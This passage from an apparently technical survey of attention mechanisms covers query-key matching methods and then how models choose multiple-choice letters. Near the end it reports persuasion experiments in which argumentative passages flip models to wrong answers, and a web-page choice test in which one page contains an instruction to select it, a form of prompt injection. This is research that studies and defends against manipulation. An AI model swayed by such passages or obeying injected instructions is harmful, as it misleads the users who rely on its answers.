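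ACC++ builds a circuit by starting from the components that directly affect the answer and repeating the procedure for each head it reaches. This needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt. The table compares the circuits for the name task with those from ACC, an earlier version of the method. The last two columns are about natural-language descriptions of the signals.

| Model | Nodes, ACC to ACC++ | Connections, ACC to ACC++ | Signals judged interpretable | Median accuracy of descriptions |
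|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 to 85 | 639 to 154 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 to 76 | 354 to 147 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 to 87 | 7,086 to 215 | 31% | 0.60 |

The circuits are smaller than ACC's because ACC chose components and directions separately, so it could include combinations that did nothing, and because it replaced the softmax with a linear approximation. A node is a component at a particular token, so the 85 nodes in GPT-2 small are not directly comparable with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found.

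A smaller circuit is an improvement only if it keeps the signals that matter. By construction, removing the signals that ACC++ selects lowers the attention weight below the threshold. But the method ranks the candidates only once, at the start, and removes them greedily, so it may not find the smallest set, and other sets might work too. In a separate check, Franco and colleagues found that altering the selected signals changed performance on the name task more than altering random ones did, even though the residual vectors hardly changed.

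A language model wrote each description after seeing 40 short texts in which the signal was strong. A language model acting as judge then used the description to try to tell 20 of these texts from 20 random ones. Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the strong examples than for the random ones. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and a description only had to do significantly better than that. The 63% of signals that passed in GPT-2 small therefore have descriptions that carry some information but may not be accurate. The share was lowest in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

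In a trace of Gemma-2 2B on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas". The head then carries "Austin" to the end of the prompt. The description of that signal is informative because it mentions geographic associations, but other descriptions, such as "predictable continuations", could apply to almost any text. ACC++ doesn't trace what causes an MLP to write a signal, so the trace doesn't show how the layer 17 MLP came to write this one.

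### When distance changes the match

Gemma-2, Pythia and Llama use rotary position encoding, which complicates the idea of a fixed pair of directions. The model groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When it takes the dot product, only the difference between the two rotations matters:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\top}R_{i-j}\,k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

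Because of the rotation, the same content can match at one distance and not at another. Suppose one pair of numbers points the same way in the query and the key before rotation, and turns by 90 degrees per token. This pair raises the score when the query and key are at the same position, has no effect when the key is one token back, and lowers the score when the key is two tokens back. Other pairs turn so slowly that their effect hardly changes over short distances.

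One could decompose a separate matrix for each distance, as ACC did. Franco and colleagues instead move the rotation into the token vectors. They replace $x_i$ at the destination and $x_j$ at the source with

$$\tilde{x}_i = W_Q^{+}R_i W_Q\,x_i, \qquad \tilde{x}_j = W_K^{+}R_j W_K\,x_j,$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the rotations for the two positions and $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which here satisfies $WW^{+} = I$. Multiplying $\tilde{x}_i$ by $W_Q$ gives the rotated query, and multiplying $\tilde{x}_j$ by $W_K$ gives the rotated key, so $\tilde{x}_i^{\top}W_{QK}\tilde{x}_j$ has the right value with a single $W_{QK}$. The method can fold in biases in a similar way.

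This makes the calculation easier but does not remove the effect of position. If a component writes the same vector at two tokens, the transformed vectors differ and can lie along different singular directions. A signal in one of these models may therefore reflect both a token's content and its position.

### Isolating a match that one already suspects

ACC++ finds signals and then interprets them, whereas Lee and colleagues start with a property, such as the identity of the jam, and look for the directions through which queries and keys match on it.

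The method, called contrastive covariance, compares one query with two keys. One key matches the query on the chosen property and the other does not, while everything else about the two keys stays the same. To see why this isolates the property, suppose that two independent properties, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each averaging zero, determine the queries and keys:

$$q = B_1 z_1 + B_2 z_2, \qquad k = A_1 z_1' + A_2 z_2'.$$

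For the matching key $k^+$, $z_1' = z_1$. For the other key $k^-$, $z_1'$ has a different value. Both keys have the same $z_2'$. Averaging the product $qk^{\top}$ over many examples gives

$$\mathbb{E}[q\,k^{+\top}] = B_1\,\mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1^{\top}]\,A_1^{\top} + B_2\,\mathbb{E}[z_2 z_2'^{\top}]\,A_2^{\top},$$

$$\mathbb{E}[q\,k^{-\top}] = B_1\,\mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1'^{\top}]\,A_1^{\top} + B_2\,\mathbb{E}[z_2 z_2'^{\top}]\,A_2^{\top}.$$

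Terms that mix the two properties have vanished because the properties are independent and average zero. Subtracting one line from the other also removes everything that involves $z_2$:

$$\Delta C = B_1\big(\mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1^{\top}] - \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1'^{\top}]\big)A_1^{\top}.$$

A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the query and key directions for $z_1$. The number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the matrix's squared size estimates how many dimensions the property takes up.

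Lee and colleagues first tried this on small attention heads trained on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. The method recovered the number of dimensions when the head had enough dimensions for both properties. When it didn't, the head represented the properties in shared directions, and the method no longer separated them properly. Even heads with enough dimensions often split a property into smaller independent parts, so what a researcher defines as one property may not be one unit in the model.

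To test the directions, they exchanged part of the keys of two tokens. If $P$ projects onto the key directions for the property, the new key for the original token is

$$\tilde{k}_{\text{original}} = k_{\text{original}} + P\,(k_{\text{target}} - k_{\text{original}}),$$

and the target token's key changes the other way. In the artificial task, exchanging both properties moved all the attention from the original token to the target. Random directions had a smaller effect.

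They then studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) took up one dimension. Swapping keys within these five dimensions moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal much more effectively than swapping them within five random dimensions. It did not move all of the attention, so these heads also match on something else.

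For the boxes, the contrasts had to separate order from identity. Lee and colleagues isolated order by keeping the same nine objects, shuffling their places in the list, and always asking about the same object. They isolated identity by comparing prompts that had different objects in the same place. Order took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Exchanging either the order part or the identity part of the keys moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Random directions had a negligible effect. The order directions also worked for objects not used to find them, which suggests that the match does not depend on particular words.

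Because the score is linear in the query, a researcher can also split the query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder, and calculate how much each contributes to the score. In one example, the identity part contributed more than the order part, though it also has more dimensions. The split also showed partial matches with the wrong boxes, which the softmax might have hidden. But part of the score remained unexplained, and if the order and identity directions overlap, the split depends on which set the researcher removes first.

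The method's main limitation is that it requires a prior guess about what the head matches on. Finding the singular directions of $W_{QK}$ requires no such guess, but each direction may not correspond to a single property.

### Writing the score in terms of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, take their directions from sparse autoencoders. These are networks that researchers train to rewrite each residual vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. A researcher can usually give a feature a label by looking at the texts that activate it. If $f_a(x)$ is the strength of feature $a$, $d_a$ its direction, $\beta$ a constant and $e$ the error in the reconstruction, then

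$$x = \sum_a f_a(x)\,d_a + \beta + e.$$

Substituting this for both the destination and the source gives

$$\sqrt{d_h}\,s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i) f_b(x_j)\,d_a^{\top}W_{QK}d_b + \sum_a f_a(x_i)\,d_a^{\top}W_{QK}\beta + \sum_b f_b(x_j)\,\beta^{\top}W_{QK}d_b + \beta^{\top}W_{QK}\beta + \text{error terms}.$$

Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. Listing them by size shows which feature at the destination interacts with which feature at the source. The terms add up exactly to the score only because they include the error terms. These can be large even when the stream as a whole is reconstructed well, because a head reads only a small part of the stream and the error could lie mostly in that part.

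The list also explains only the score at one source, while the attention weight depends on the scores at all of them. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expansion to show how this matters, and also examines how each source feature affects what the head writes. Suppose a head at "speaks" attends to "Vancouver" and helps predict "English". If "Montreal" is also in the text, the query may match it more strongly than "Vancouver", and the value at "Montreal" may lower the prediction of "English". The head then supports "English" less, although "speaks" and "Vancouver" match as strongly as before.

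Friedman and colleagues found such suppressing interactions for more than a quarter of the features they studied in the first layer of GPT-2 small. A researcher who looked only at texts that strongly activate a feature would tend to miss these interactions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every source, including negative ones, but they had to look for important inhibitory effects by hand.

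### Which heads to examine

Most attention scores in a model have nothing to do with a given behaviour, so Kamath and colleagues use an attribution graph to choose which heads to examine. The graph estimates how much each feature in a prompt contributes to later features and to the answer. Earlier versions of these graphs treated attention patterns as fixed, so they could show that a feature at one token influenced the answer, but not which heads carried the influence or why those heads attended to that token.

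A head loading measures how much of a connection between two features goes through a particular head. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$f_s(x_j)\,f_t(x_i)\,\big(d_t^{\top}W_{OV}^{(h)}d_s\big)\,A_{ij}^{(h)}.$$

A head's loading is large only if the head attends to the source and its OV circuit turns the source feature into something like the target feature. A head with an attention weight of 0.9 on the right token can still have a loading near zero if its OV circuit produces something unlike the target feature.

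The features must be in adjacent layers because the number of routes through heads from one feature to another grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. The drawback is that contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear, so a graph may apply only to the prompt it came from.

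### "Aunt Sally" and opposites

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The QK attributions suggested that, at the second "Aunt", the relevant heads' queries matched features for names in general and, more specifically, a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. An ordinary induction head would instead find "Sally" because the token before it matches the current token, "Aunt".

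Other heads had carried the information about aunts to "Sally". Their queries at "Sally" contained features for first names, which matched features at the first "Aunt" for titles that come before names. These heads did the job of previous-token heads, but the largest terms in their scores concerned the kind of word rather than its position. Kamath and colleagues did not study the role of position, which could matter if a text mentions several titles and names. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes an even looser form of induction in poetry, where the query at "gleam" includes a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line.

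To test their account, Kamath and colleagues scaled the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only where it entered the keys of heads with high loadings. When they removed the feature, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". Since this did not change the values, it is good evidence that the feature affects where the heads attend.

However, they had to change between about 3% and 10% of the model's heads at once. They suspect that if they changed fewer, other heads would compensate, as in the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues described. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many.

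A head can match on several things independently. For example, when the aunt is "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", the feature for "Mary" in the query matches a feature for the token after "Mary" in the key. The aunt-or-uncle features in the query and key also match each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature, are weak. The constant part of the query also interacts with features for names, so these heads tend to attend to names regardless of the current token.

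The model also completes "The opposite of 'small' is", written in French, with "grand" ("large"). An earlier graph had shown features for "small" leading to features for "large", and the researchers had guessed that certain heads reverse a word's meaning. Using head loadings, they traced the connection to a limited set of heads. These heads' scores depended partly on features for "opposite" in the query and features for adjectives in the key.

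Suppressing the "opposite" features in the query made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" and French synonyms for "small". Suppressing the adjective features in the key had a similar but smaller effect. These interventions support the account of why the heads attend to "petit", but they don't directly test whether the heads' OV circuits turn "small" into "large". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives a similar account of a model trained to use few attention connections. In that model, matching features lead a few heads to attend to the relevant word, and their OV circuits map the representation of "large" to that of "small".

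### Matching as a test of whether two things fit

In the examples so far, a match helps a head find information to copy or transform. Kamath and colleagues also found heads for which the match itself seems to be the information. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model works out the banana's colour and compares it with the stated one, as they had expected.

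Instead, two sets of heads attend from the colour to "banana" under different conditions. In what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, the interaction of yellow with banana raises the attention score, and that of red with banana lowers it. In discordance heads, these effects are reversed. A concordance head's OV circuit then writes a feature for plausible properties, while a discordance head's OV circuit writes a feature for discordant statements.

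In the yellow prompt, the researchers weakened a feature for yellow in the queries of these heads and strengthened one for red. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads behaved similarly for sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The heads' weights, analysed without features, also fit this account, because the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues apply the same tools to multiple-choice questions, where the query has to match the right option.

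### Matches that spread across heads

All these methods examine one head's $W_{QK}$ at a time, even if an intervention then changes many heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* instead decomposes each weight matrix of a language model with four layers, 67 million parameters and six heads per attention layer. Each matrix becomes a sum of pieces $UV^{\top}$, where $V$ is the direction a piece reads and $U$ is the direction it writes. The query matrices of a layer's six heads form one large matrix, so a single piece can affect all six heads.

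Training favours pieces that matter on few inputs. A second network predicts which pieces matter at each token, and removing any combination of the others, partly or wholly, should barely change the model's output. If training only removed them all together, two pieces with opposite effects could cancel out and both look unimportant, so it also searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

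For head $h$ and distance $\tau$, the query-key interaction becomes

$$\sum_{c,c'} (V_c\cdot x_i)\,\big(U_c^{(h)\top}R_\tau\,U_{c'}^{(h)}\big)\,(V_{c'}\cdot x_j),$$

where $c$ is a query piece and $c'$ a key piece. The directions they read, $V_c$ and $V_{c'}$, are the same for every head. What varies between heads is how strongly the two pieces interact at each distance. This also deals with rotary encoding openly, since one can plot the strength of each pair against distance.

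In the layer that the paper studies most closely, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces are in use. One pair is active at nearly every token and, in several heads, interacts most strongly at short distances. Removing its query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attend there, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect. A conventional analysis would probably have labelled the head that gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token as the previous-token head, and missed that the other heads perform the same computation. These heads seem to read mostly different parts of the stream, though the evidence is weak. If they do, the repetition may allow the layer to move more information than one head could.

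Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts strongly with only two key pieces, one for "it" and one mainly for "there", so it usually affects the output only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, as in "it is", and not after "he" or "they". This interaction occurs mostly in one head and to a lesser extent in another. The match is crude, because a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The value pieces that tend to matter at the same time are also spread over several heads, so a head may not be the right unit for describing what the layer moves, either.

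The decomposition is approximate. The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71. Using only the pieces judged important for each token raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had already reached that range after 8% to 12% of its training. A long enough search for damaging combinations also found some that made the output completely different. The claim about attention to recent tokens rests on a direct ablation, so it does not depend on the whole decomposition being accurate.

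Evidence from other models also suggests that attention computations spread across heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features to reproduce what an attention layer does in an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to one head, they needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. In another experiment, learning features for two attention layers together took about half as many active features as learning them separately. They present these results as preliminary.

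Each head still applies its own softmax, so tokens compete for attention within a head, not across the layer. But one match can influence the scores in several heads, and one head can use several matches. This may be another reason Kamath and colleagues had to change so many heads in the "Aunt Sally" experiment. Freezing the other heads' patterns prevented them from compensating and cut the number by more than half, but more than one head still had to be changed. Those heads may all have been using the same match in the unaltered model.

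## How do models pick a lettered answer, and how does persuasion change it?

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and then give that option's letter, which is a separate skill. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested three sizes of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on the MMLU benchmark of exam questions. The 7-billion-parameter version picked the right letter 26% of the time, hardly better than guessing among four options. It scored 32% when the researchers ignored the letters and compared the probabilities of the answer texts. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text.

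Researchers have studied how models pick a lettered answer by examining whole layers, single directions in an attention head's keys, and levels in between. They have also used multiple-choice questions to study persuasion, where a few sentences of bad argument make a model switch from the right letter to a wrong one.

### Which layers settle the letter?

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) patched the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time. They used two benchmarks and a task that needs no outside knowledge, in which the prompt says that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours. Each question came in several versions with the right option in different places, so the researchers could patch the state from a run where the answer was "B" into a run where it was "A".

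In Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer model, patches before layer 24 generally left the answer at "A", while patches from layer 24 onwards changed it to "B". Layer 24 also stood out when the model had to choose the best ending for a passage, so its role isn't limited to copying colours. Wiegreffe and colleagues then patched the outputs of attention and MLPs separately, and found that the effect at layer 24 came from a single attention head.

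Later layers make the chosen letter more probable. When the researchers converted each component's output into logits, attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 favoured the right letter over the others. The MLPs raised the logits of all four letters about equally, which may help the model answer with a letter but doesn't help it choose which one.

Unusual labels changed this pattern. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right label only at layer 29. Layer 29 was also the key layer when the right option was in the same place in both runs but one run used letters and the other used numbers. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right option and layer 29 the symbol found there. Patching the stream can't test this directly, because it replaces the position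 and the symbol together.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, used probes to separate choosing an option from finding its letter in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained the probes on ordinary prompts, then shuffled the labels while keeping the options in order. At the line break after the last option, probes in the middle layers still predicted the right option's position, but not its new letter. Closer to the answer, probes in late layers predicted the letter but no longer the position. To test whether the models use this information, Wong and colleagues also patched the residual stream along the probes' directions. They report that the results support the same order, with the model choosing an option first and then its letter.

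### The heads that fetch the letter in Chinchilla

A layer patch at the last token doesn't show which earlier tokens the information came from. Lieberum and colleagues had already studied this in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which has 80 layers with 64 heads each. They calculated how much each component directly raised the right letter relative to the average of the four letters. 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Patching all 45 from a question with a different answer recovered most of the model's performance on that question.

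Some of these heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call correct letter heads, attend from the last token to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's logit. Others attend mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer is, or to all four labels about equally.

It may seem odd that the correct letter heads attend to the labels and not to the answers. In "(B) 1945", the label comes before the year, and the model can't draw on later tokens, so the vector at "B" contains nothing about 1945. These heads therefore probably look up the letter of an option that the model has already chosen. (A label can carry information about the options before it, so this argument isn't watertight.)

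To find out what directs these heads, the researchers patched paths from earlier components to their queries. The strongest and most consistent effect came from head 24.18, which has little direct effect on the answer. It attends from the last token to the end of the correct option's text. Lieberum and colleagues call such heads content gatherers. The effect of content gatherers on the correct letter heads is an example of query composition.

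They next asked what the correct letter heads match on, splitting each query and key into an average part, marked with a bar, and a part specific to the prompt or label, marked with a $\delta$:

$$q\cdot k = \bar q\cdot\bar k + q_\delta\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot k_\delta + q_\delta\cdot k_\delta.$$

Only the last two terms can favour one label over another, and in practice only the final one carried information about the right answer. The query varied with the answer and specified which label to find, so the mechanism was not simply an average query matching a label marked "correct".

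The researchers then compressed the centred queries and keys to three dimensions, which kept roughly 65% to 80% of their variation. Attention worked as well with the compressed vectors as with the full ones. The keys for the four labels lay roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each answer pointed towards the matching corner. The averages of four equal groups, measured from their common mean, always fit in three dimensions, so the number three is less informative than it may seem. The more useful finding is that the model didn't need the rest of the queries and keys to choose among the labels.

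Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these dimensions encode "Nth item in a list". Changing the line breaks to full stops or semicolons, or removing the opening sentence, made no real difference. If the guess is right, the same directions should also work for other labels, but with random capital letters, patching the compressed attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions but were weaker along them. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did the task badly and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

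The directions therefore seem to encode partly a position in a list and partly the specific letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues tried to summarise a correct letter head in a few lines of pseudocode, with names such as "item number" for the keys, but concluded that the names were only approximately right. They also did not establish how the content gatherers find the right option.

### Is there a "correct answer" feature?

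Kamath and colleagues studied this step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the question "In what year did World War II end?" with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. They used head loadings to find a fairly small set of heads that connect the "B" in the prompt to the answer "B", and QK attributions to examine what those heads match on.

The keys at the right option contained features for correct answers. These interacted with the constant part of the query, giving the heads a general tendency to attend to correct answers, and with query features active when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthened that tendency. In the equation above, the constant part belongs to $\bar q\cdot k_\delta$, a term that carried no information about the answer in Chinchilla's correct letter heads. Kamath and colleagues' heads find the right option largely from information in the keys, whereas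 the correct letter heads rely on a query that already identifies it.

The researchers tested this account by weakening the "correct answer" features in the keys at option B. In two further tests, they also strengthened these features at option A or option C. Each change applied from the start of an option's text to the start of the next option's text, including the next label. They report that the resulting changes in the answer support the account.

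The attribution graph suggests that this feature arises from features linking 1945 with the end of the war and from features of the question, but reconstruction errors hid how attention combines them. A match between query and key features can also reduce attention to an answer. Another article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes models that answer wrongly under "harm pressure" because "harm detection" features in the keys and a "refusal" feature in the query lower attention to the right answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%.

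The LessWrong essay *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* objects that when the options come before the question, the tokens of an option can't indicate whether it is correct, because the model hasn't yet reached the question. Yet some Llama models score at least 90% on certain kinds of question in either order. In three such cases, the heads with the largest direct effects were nearly the same in both orders, and the top ones had the same ranking.

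This shows that a model can answer without a correct-answer feature, but not that it doesn't use one when the question comes first. Direct effects identify the heads that write the letter at the end, and those heads could do the same job no matter how earlier heads had chosen the option. The essay acknowledges this limitation. It also examines only cases where changing the order did little harm. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 55.2% when the options came first. One might expect this drop if the model normally relied on a correct-answer feature, but it may also have seen that format less often in training.

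### Which heads does persuasion act on?

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied what happens when a persuasive passage leads a model to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise answer correctly. Each prompt gave a factual question, then a passage arguing for one wrong answer, then four options. In the clean version, a neutral sentence replaced the passage. The model's instructions were to put accuracy before agreeing with the user.

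The researchers used 489 questions, each with nine passages that appealed to logic, credibility or emotion. Without the passages, Llama-3 8B answered 61.76% of the questions correctly. When the researchers added the passages to those questions, the model gave a wrong answer 46.65% of the time. In the other three models, the rate ranged from 34% to 63%.

Sun and colleagues then restored the clean output of one component at a time in the persuaded run. One or two heads in each model, which they call decision heads, stood out. The table shows how much restoring each head raised the probability of the right answer, in percentage points. The last column shows the result of restoring only the head's attention pattern.

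| Model | Head | Whole output | Attention pattern only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 17.24 | 47.28 | 42.10 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 29.11 | 65.72 | 56.87 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 18.19 | 36.42 | 27.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.31 | 36.10 | 28.16 |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.29 | 28.36 | 19.93 |

In Llama-3, the next most effective head restored only 12.00 points. Patching all of layer 17 would have combined head 17.24 with 31 others, so it could not have shown that the effect was so concentrated in one head.

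These figures come from cases where persuasion clearly worked. The researchers started with the 131 questions that all four models answered correctly. They kept only passages that made the model switch to the intended wrong answer, and required the model's top answer to lead the next option by at least ten percentage points both before and after the switch. This left 277 of 1,179 question-passage pairs for Llama-3, covering 64 questions. This selection makes the effect easier to measure, but the 47.28-point figure may not apply to cases where the model's top two options are close.

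Sun and colleagues also found that the outputs of head 17.24, one of the decision heads, form four clusters, one for each option. The output jumps from the right option's cluster to that of the option the passage argues for when persuasion succeeds, and stays where it was when persuasion fails. Three directions account for 84.54% of the variation, which again is about what four distinct clusters would produce. Patching gives better evidence that these directions matter. Restoring the output along them raised the probability of the right answer by 50.41 points, while restoring the rest of the output lowered it by 0.36.

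The decision heads are not specific to persuasion. In another test, extra context gave the model a good reason to move from "cannot be determined" to a definite answer. Head 17.24 in Llama-3 and head 29.11 in Gemma-3 again had the largest effects. Copying in the output of that one head produced the supported answer in 44.6% of cases in Llama-3 and 47.4% in Gemma-3. In Qwen3, the two decision heads ranked first and third, but copying in their outputs individually produced the supported answer in only 6.0% and 1.4% of cases. Persuasion therefore seems to work through heads that normally help the model choose an option, although a single head is not always enough to change the choice.

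### Do the decision heads weigh the evidence or copy an option?

Restoring a head's whole output can't show whether persuasion changed which tokens the head attended to or what information it carried from them. The researchers first examined the OV circuit. They averaged the vectors at each option's tokens, multiplied each average by the head's $W_{OV}$, and compared the result with the head's output when the model chooses each option. For head 17.24, the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was above 0.99 for matching options and much lower for others.

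The comparison is good evidence that head 17.24 copies a code already present in each option's tokens. The match was less close in some other heads, though the right option always had the highest similarity. Averages can also hide variation between prompts, so the comparison doesn't establish that head 17.24 copies equally well every time.

The intervention on the attention pattern gives more direct evidence that persuasion works largely by changing which option the head attends to. Restoring the clean pattern over the list of options, while leaving the persuaded values in place, had most of the effect of restoring the whole output (42.10 points against 47.28 in Llama-3). The difference between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of content, since pattern and values can interact.

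It is also unclear what information the heads copy. The four clusters could represent positions, letters or both, because Sun and colleagues shuffled the answers but kept the labels in order from A to D, so the second option was always "B". Shuffling the labels, as Wong and colleagues did, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

### One direction that steers the choice

Changing the attention pattern doesn't show whether persuasion acts through the query or the keys. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for one direction on each side that together reproduce the head's attention scores as closely as possible. If $x_T$ is the vector at the last token and $x_j$ the vector at a source, the approximation is

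$$\sqrt{d_h}\,s_{Tj} \approx (u_q\cdot x_T)\,(u_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,u_k)\,(u_k\cdot x_j).$$

The first factor depends only on the last token, and the second is a constant for the head. Their product is the same for every option and was positive on all the prompts tested. Only the third factor, which measures how far an option's vector points along $u_k$, determines which option scores highest. (The formula leaves out rotary encoding, but removing the rotation from the full calculation left the most-attended option unchanged in at least 94% of prompts.)

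Persuasion could reverse the choice without changing the query. Suppose the product of the first two factors, divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$, is 2. If the right option has a value of 3 along $u_k$ and the wrong one has 1, their scores are 6 and 2, and the right option gets about 55 times as much attention. If the passage raises the wrong option's value from 1 to 4, its score becomes 8, and it gets about seven times as much attention as the right one.

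To test whether the good approximation was a coincidence, the researchers intervened on the direction. They removed the part of every key that lies along it, then added a chosen amount back at the line break that ends one option. When they added eight standard deviations, Llama-3 chose that option 55.71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%. The rates were 75.89% in Gemma-3, 87.74% in OLMo-2, and 89.52% in Qwen3, where they changed both decision heads. The rate stayed at about 25% when they changed the values instead, or used a random direction in the keys.

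This shows that the direction can control the choice. However, Llama-3 still chose a different option in 44% of cases after a very large change, probably because of other heads or other directions in the same head's keys.

### How the passage changes the keys

The altered direction is already present at the options when the decision heads read them, so an earlier part of the model must have put it there. To locate the source, Sun and colleagues replaced the name of the wrong answer in the passage with a generic phrase but kept the name among the options. For example, "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator".

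They then patched the output of attention at the option tokens, one layer at a time, between runs with and without the name. Patching a few layers, generally several layers before the decision heads, changed both the answer and the options' values along $u_k$. To check that this effect passed through the decision heads, the researchers repeated the patches while holding those heads' attention patterns fixed, and the effect on the answer became much smaller. When they instead copied only the altered patterns into an otherwise unchanged run, much of the effect returned.

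Next they chose eight earlier heads in each model and patched all eight at once. The right answer's probability differs between the two runs, and the table shows how much of that difference the patch transferred.

| Model | From the run with the name | From the run without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 72% | 46% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12% | 63% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32% | 26% |

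Patching from the run with the name pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and patching from the run without it pushes the model back. The eight heads are clearly important in Llama-3 and OLMo-2, but they explain Qwen3's behaviour less completely. In Gemma-3, patching from the run without the name works much better than the reverse, which suggests that changing the model's answer also depends on other heads.

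On average, the chosen heads gave 39.7% of their attention from the wrong option's text to the passage. Pieces of the name received 28.6% of that attention, though they made up only 5.5% of the passage's tokens, and more than half went to other words. These figures measure where the heads attend, but not which words caused the effect.

The passage can also persuade the model without the name. When Sun and colleagues replaced names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, the share of wrong answers fell from 46.65% to 33.59% in Llama-3 and from 53.88% to 26.72% in Qwen3. The same decision heads still had the largest effects. The experiments that trace the earlier heads would tend to miss this kind of persuasion, because they used only generic phrases that brought the model back to the right answer. They are therefore better evidence of how a name in the passage influences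 the choice than of how an argument does.

### Can changing the keys prevent persuasion?

If persuasion works through the keys of the decision heads, correcting those keys should make the models harder to persuade. Sun and colleagues froze each model and trained a small addition to the key matrix of each decision head:

$$k_j = W_K x_j + B\,(A^{\top}x_j).$$

Here $A^{\top}$ reduces the vector at each token to two numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers into an adjustment to the key. The adjustment affects only the attention of the decision heads at the last token. Training rewarded attention to the right option and right answers under persuasion, and penalised changes to the model's answers on clean prompts.

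| Model | Accuracy under persuasion | With the correction | With the correction reversed | Clean decisions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.70% | 75.13% | 22.22% | 95.24% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 67.61% | 79.91% | 36.64% | 95.74% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 48.81% | 90.08% | 7.14% | 96.43% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.38% | 75.13% | 14.81% | 95.24% |

Accuracy rose by 12.30 to 41.27 points on questions held out from training. Unlike the patching experiments, this test included passages that the original model had resisted, so the gains don't come from testing only on its failures. However, the test sets were small, and the 95% interval for Llama-3's corrected accuracy runs from 65% to 85%.

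This result calls for caution, because Wang and Veitch found in their work on truthful answers that an optimised edit can succeed at heads with no special role. As a control, Sun and colleagues trained the same kind of correction on random heads in the same layers, and accuracy rose by less than one point. This is good evidence that the keys of the decision heads matter, but weaker evidence for the single direction $u_k$, because the training wasn't restricted to that direction.

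The correction also works on kinds of appeal it wasn't trained on. When the researchers trained it on two of the three kinds and tested it on the third, accuracy rose by 8.5 to 45.2 points. In a second task, the model had to choose the best of four web pages, one of which contained an instruction to select it. A correction trained for this task reduced how often Llama-3 chose that page from 83.66% to 36.60%, and how often OLMo-2 did from 47.06% to 1.96%. But it had larger side effects than in the first task. When no page contained such an instruction, it left only 67.97% to 82.35% of choices unchanged across the four models.

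### Do these studies describe the same heads?

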